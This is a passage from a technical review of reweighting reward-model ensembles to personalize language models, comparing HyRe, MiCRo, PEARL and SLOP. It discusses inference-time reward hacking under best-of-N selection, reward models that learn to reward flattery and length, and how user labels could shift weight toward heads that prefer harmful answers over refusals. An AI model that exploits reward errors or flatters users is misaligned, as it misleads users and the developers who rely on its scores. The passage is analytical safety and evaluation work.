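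Another explanation, given in an appendix, is that some shifted data are no more ambiguous than the training data. Equal weights would then be close to the best available, whereas if the problem were coverage, even the best weights would do badly. The results don't include oracle weights for these data sets, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The set-up may also be responsible for the four null results. By default, HyRe used 32 labels from the whole target data set. If it did so here, every Amazon reviewer got the same weights, and the test did not measure adaptation to one reviewer. HyRe also counts every error equally, while the measures in the table mostly depend on the worst-served group or on rare species. A sample of 32 labels may include very few examples of either. The cause of the null results is therefore still unclear.

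HyRe also gave mixed results under milder shifts. Across three regression data sets whose test inputs came from the extremes of the range, it reduced the shared-base ensemble's error by about 5% on one and less than 1% on the other two.

### The same update with different heads

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that coverage matters. It applies HyRe's update to two different sets of heads, using HelpSteer2 and RPR, data sets with separate judgements of qualities such as verbosity, clarity and humour. It converts the judgements on each quality into preference labels and mixes them, so the same pair of responses can appear with opposite labels.

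| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| HyRe with shared-base heads | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| HyRe's update with MiCRo heads | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| MiCRo with its own weights | 78.3% | 82.2% |

With its usual kind of heads, HyRe did worse than a single reward model on HelpSteer2. Changing the heads added 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and more than 21 on RPR. Both versions of HyRe used 16 labels for each quality.

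MiCRo's heads differ because of the training loss. Instead of adding up a separate loss for each head, as HyRe does, MiCRo minimises this loss for each labelled pair:

−log Σ f_k(x) × sigmoid( r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected) )

In MiCRo's loss, f_k(x) is the weight that a small network, called a router, gives to head k for prompt x. Only the weighted average of the heads' predictions has to fit the label, so heads with opposite preferences can remain after training. For example, on a pair with evenly split labels, two equally weighted heads with score differences of +3 and −3 together predict 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69, the same as two heads at zero. HyRe's training loss instead pulls every head towards a score difference of zero on such a pair.

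The loss doesn't favour heads with opposite preferences on such a pair, so it is still limited by anonymous labels. Only patterns across different prompts and comparisons can push the heads to specialise.

A rival team ran the comparison and gave both methods the same number of heads, though HyRe may need more. Some of the test sets are also small; the clarity scores, for example, are consistent with a set of 53 comparisons. The researchers removed training pairs on which all the qualities agreed, so conflicts between qualities were unusually common. When they trained on preference-700K, a large general collection, and tested on RPR, MiCRo scored 81.1% and a single reward model scored 80.0%. Better heads may therefore help much less when the training data contain only ordinary amounts of disagreement.

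### One set of weights for every topic

HyRe's weights don't depend on the prompt. Suppose a user wants brief answers about code and detailed answers about history, and one of two heads always scores brief answers higher while the other always scores detailed answers higher. If eight of the user's ten labels are about code, the brevity head makes two errors and the detail head makes eight. The brevity head then gets about 400 times as much weight, and the user gets brief answers about history too. Twenty labels in the same proportions would raise the ratio to about 160,000, so more labels push the weights further toward brevity, even though that is wrong for history.

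Balancing the labels across topics doesn't solve the problem. With five labels on each topic, each head gets five wrong, so the weights stay equal and the averaged reward doesn't clearly favor one response over another on either topic.

Preferences that vary by topic can cause another coverage failure, in which no head matches the user. Each head's score depends on the prompt, so one head could score brief answers higher for code and detailed answers higher for history, and HyRe would give that head more weight for a user with those preferences. But a user who chooses between two styles on each of ten topics could have any of 1,024 preference patterns, and an ensemble of 100 heads is unlikely to contain them all.

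Reweighting can fail when the labels come from a different type of task than the one being tested. Lee, Williams and colleagues found that HyRe was 27 points less accurate on mathematics when it had labels only from sensitive questions than when it had mathematics labels. A real person's tastes may change enough between topics to cause similar losses, but this is only a prediction.

*EXACT* (2026) models a user's prompts as coming from several topics, each with its own centre in feature space. It proves that a single average over all the prompts stays a fixed distance from some of these centres, an error that collecting more labelled examples wouldn't remove. Averaging only over examples retrieved for their similarity to the current prompt removes the error, provided there are enough of them. The theorem concerns the positions of prompts, so it applies to preferences only to the extent that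 they follow topics.

HyRe could copy this idea by counting errors only on labels from similar prompts. This would take little computation, but each topic would have fewer labels. Ten labels spread over five topics leave two per topic, so no head could get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. A head could also very easily match both labels by chance.

MiCRo uses a router to set the head weights for each prompt. For each labelled example, it multiplies each head's current weight by exp(−loss/τ), much as HyRe does, and trains the router to predict the resulting weights from the prompt's text. The developer collects these labels once instead of asking each user for them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 50 examples per quality, or 450 in total for RPR and 250 for HelpSteer2.

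Each example given to the router came with added text describing what the user cared about, which a real system might not have. The results therefore show that weights can follow a stated wish, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people's wishes are often implicit. Even with this text, the router did 7.5 points worse on RPR than using labels directly.

Another option is to store the preferences in words. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) reports that its written summaries of a user's preferences transferred between settings, such as from recommendations to dialogue, while the methods it compared against did not. A written summary can also include a condition, such as "brief, but only for code", which a fixed list of head weights can't. But a language model has to read and apply the summary correctly, which takes more computation than multiplying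 scores by weights.

### Preferences that change

HyRe weights all errors equally when it adds them up, so a label from last year counts as much as one from today. Suppose one head gets 4 of a user's first 20 labels wrong and another gets 16 wrong. The user's taste then reverses, so the first head gets 80% of new labels wrong and the second gets 20% wrong. The 12-error gap shrinks by 0.6 errors per label on average, so the two heads become equal after 20 new labels. In general, after a complete reversal, it takes as many new labels to make the heads equal as the user gave before it.

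A simple remedy is to multiply all the old error counts by 0.9 whenever a new label arrives. In the same example, the heads would be level after about six new labels. But the expected gap between two heads' error counts then levels off at ten times the difference in their error rates. If one head is wrong 5 percentage points less often than another, its expected lead is at most half an error, so at τ = 1 it gets only about 1.6 times the weight even after thousands of labels. Discounting old labels also breaks the coherence requirement behind HyRe's update.

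Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested what happens to personalised models when preferences change. They trained a model on PRISM ratings to choose among four chatbot replies. Then they flipped the ratings of some users, so that each of those users' favourite replies became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen replies on a scale from 0 to 1:

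| Users flipped | Random choice | Fixed model | Updated model | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

With half the users flipped, the fixed model did no better than choosing at random, and versions of MRM and VRF built for this test scored 0.554 and 0.544, also close to random. With three quarters flipped, the fixed model did clearly worse. Continuing to train on new ratings recovered much of the loss.

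PEARL also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error exceeds that average, PEARL raises its uncertainty about the features involved, which makes it more likely to try replies it would otherwise avoid, and keeps what it has learned about other features. This method needs steady feedback. The scores in the table come after ten passes over the same interactions. After one pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the ordinary updated model with a quarter of users flipped, and the two were statistically tied with half flipped.

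The experiment simulated changes in preference by flipping all of a person's ratings, which is probably much harsher than a real change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that someone who starts to want longer answers still wants them to be accurate, but flipping every rating also reverses any preference for accuracy. The experiment therefore measures the damage from an extreme change, and doesn't show how often people's preferences change or by how much.

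The test also seems to understate how well simple forgetting works. A method that kept only the latest 1,000 interactions scored 0.560 with half the users flipped, below the 0.601 of the updated model with no special forgetting mechanism. But up to 1,500 people shared those 1,000 interactions, so the method kept less than one interaction per person on average. Forgetting each user's old labels separately could work better.

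### People who contradict themselves

A user with stable preferences may still answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose one head agrees with a user's settled preferences 90% of the time and another agrees 60% of the time. If a random 15% of the user's labels are wrong, the heads agree with 78% and 57% of the labels. The gap falls from 30 points to 21, and identifying the better head with the same reliability takes about twice as many labels.

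Random labelling mistakes slow reweighting down, but they don't systematically favour the wrong head. Consistent mistakes are worse because more labels reinforce them. For example, a user who picks the longer answer whenever they are too tired to read both will look like someone who likes long answers.

A developer could ask some questions twice to measure a user's consistency, and raise the temperature for users who often contradict themselves. Repeating questions uses up labels and gives only a rough estimate. A user who gives the wrong label 15% of the time has a 23% chance of showing no contradictions across five repeated questions.

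### Errors that every head shares

Suppose every head gives a response some personal score g_k plus the same bonus c for each extra word. Since the weights add up to one, the weighted score is

Σ w_k (g_k + c × length) = Σ w_k g_k + c × length

The length bonus that all the heads share is the same for any weights that sum to one, even if some are negative. Removing it would require weights that sum to zero, which would also remove everything useful that the heads have in common.

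Shared errors of this kind are well documented in reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of their ensembles overrated the same formulaic answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how reward models learn to reward length, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's opinions because these features often accompany preferred answers in training data. HyRe's heads all use one backbone and learn from one set of labels, so they are likely to share such errors, although nobody seems to have measured how many.

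Ye and colleagues penalise correlation between the reward and a list of known shortcuts during training, and report better accuracy on data unlike the training data. But the developer has to know which shortcuts to list, and some users do want long answers. For a multi-head model, it might be better to remove the length bonus from the ordinary heads and add a separate head for length, so that each user's labels can determine how much length counts.

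### Selecting responses against a few heads

When a system picks the highest-scoring of many responses, it favours those the heads score too highly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, true quality first rises and then falls as the selection gets stronger.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is nonsense is 1.6%, so choosing the highest-scoring one usually gives a good response. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, so the system usually returns nonsense.

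Reweighting can make errors in individual heads matter more because it relies on fewer heads. Suppose response quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each head has independent errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses with one head gives an average quality 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. With 43 equally weighted heads, about the average effective number that HyRe keeps after 20 labels, the figure is 1.75. Real heads share many of their errors, so spreading the weight would help less than this, but stronger reweighting still increases the effect of a favoured head's mistakes.

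Researchers have measured reward hacking in ordinary reward models, but its effect on reweighted heads is still a prediction. The summary test by Lee, Williams and colleagues didn't show reward hacking, but choosing among a limited set of existing summaries gives little opportunity to exploit errors in the heads.

The easiest defence is to select less aggressively, either by generating fewer candidates or by adding some randomness to the choice, but this loses some quality when the reward model is right. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for finding how strongly to select.

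*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes SLOP, a method that generates several responses to each prompt in a small trusted set where the true reward is known. It then chooses the weights that maximise the true reward of the responses the system would select. This would reduce the weight of a head that ranks random pairs well but overrates a few terrible responses, a problem HyRe might never detect.

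SLOP's weights don't have to be positive or sum to one, so it can also reverse a misleading scorer. Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions by combining a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. When the reward model fell below chance accuracy, about 40% on these questions, SLOP gave it a negative weight, treating the answers it preferred as more likely to be wrong. With only non-negative weights, the best option was to give it zero weight.

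SLOP needs a trusted set of examples to set its weights. Wang and colleagues used 200 questions with known answers to set two weights in that test and four in a test on school mathematics. The weights still depended heavily on the set-up. In the mathematics test, one small model got a weight of −9.4 when a second model wrote the candidate answers and +4.7 when a third did. A personal preference has no answer key, so the user would have to rate every candidate. Ten candidates for each of 20 prompts would require 200 ratings. SLOP therefore seems better suited to correcting errors shared by all users than to learning one person's tastes.

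### Labels that reward harmful answers

HyRe gives more weight to heads that agree with the user's labels, even when the user consistently marks harmful answers as better. Suppose one of 100 heads agrees with every such label and the other 99 disagree with all of them. After five labels, that one head has about 60% of the weight.

The heads that Lee, Williams and colleagues trained vary enough for this to be a concern. On RewardBench comparisons about refusing dangerous requests, the best and worst heads were 93 points apart in accuracy, so at least one head preferred the wrong answer at least 93% of the time. On XSTest prompts that an assistant should refuse, the gap was 94.8 points. No one seems to have published an attempt to steer HyRe this way, so the danger is a prediction based on measured differences between heads. The result would also depend on the assistant, because no reward model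 can select a harmful answer if every candidate the assistant generates is a refusal.

Harmful weights could also come from well-meaning users. A nurse who asks about drug overdoses may reasonably prefer answers to refusals every time, and a head that always scores compliance higher would match all of those labels. The Anthropic HH test can't rule this out, because the ensemble was barely accurate on harmlessness even before reweighting. A better test would reweight on XSTest prompts that should be answered and measure accuracy on those that shouldn't.

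Lee, Williams and colleagues propose recording the labels and weights so that a developer can audit them, filtering labels against known harmful content, and limiting the kinds of feedback that users can give. But the records would contain sensitive information about what people like, and strict filters could block legitimate users such as the nurse. Shen and colleagues suggest that, before release, developers run each head on safety data sets, have people inspect the responses it scores highly, and switch off any head that often scores rejected answers above chosen ones.

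The coverage limit makes switching off bad heads a useful safeguard. If every remaining head scores the safe answer above the harmful one, no set of non-negative weights can reverse that order, whatever labels a user gives. This protection is lost if the method allows negative weights. It also holds only where all the remaining heads score the answers correctly, and a head that passes an audit may still fail on a new kind of request. Neither paper tests its proposed safeguards.

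### Users unlike those who shaped the heads

Reweighting may work worst for the users who have the most to gain from personalisation. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer one style and 5% prefer another. A head that fits the pooled labels scores the majority style ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, higher. If the random priors make this gap vary across heads with a standard deviation of 1, there is only a 15% chance that any of 100 heads scores the minority style higher. With a 60/40 split, about 34 heads would. The true spread is unknown, but the smaller the minority, the less likely it is that any head suits its members.

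Training does little to correct this, because a small group barely affects the average loss. Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable extra loss when groups disagree, but their lower bound on this loss shrinks as the smallest group gets smaller. Suppose one group chooses A 95% of the time and another chooses it 5% of the time. If the groups are equally large, a single model's average loss is 0.495 higher than if each group had its own model. If the second group makes up 1% of people, the difference is only 0.026, although the model is still wrong about each of that group's members.

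Grouping labels by person helps a method detect a minority taste, but a small basis may still be unable to represent it. MRM gives extra weight to people whose choices it predicts badly, which could help some of them.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found a similar pattern. They divided users into three groups by how hard they were to predict before any ratings changed. With half the users flipped, PEARL beat the ordinary updated model by 3.9 points for the most predictable group and by almost nothing for the least predictable. Users could be hard to predict because their ratings are inconsistent rather than because they belong to a minority. Still, the result suggests that adaptation can mainly benefit people whose ratings the model already predicted well.

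Developers could check whether learning from other people harms users with unusual tastes. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes a control in which users share no preference structure, and compares its method with a version that learns each user from scratch. The same comparison for HyRe would need enough labels from each user with unusual tastes to train and test a separate model for them. Where the separate model performs better, a developer could fine-tune a small adapter for that person or recruit more people like them to label training data. Both options take far more resources than reweighting, and fine-tuning needs the most labels from the people whom the shared heads serve worst.
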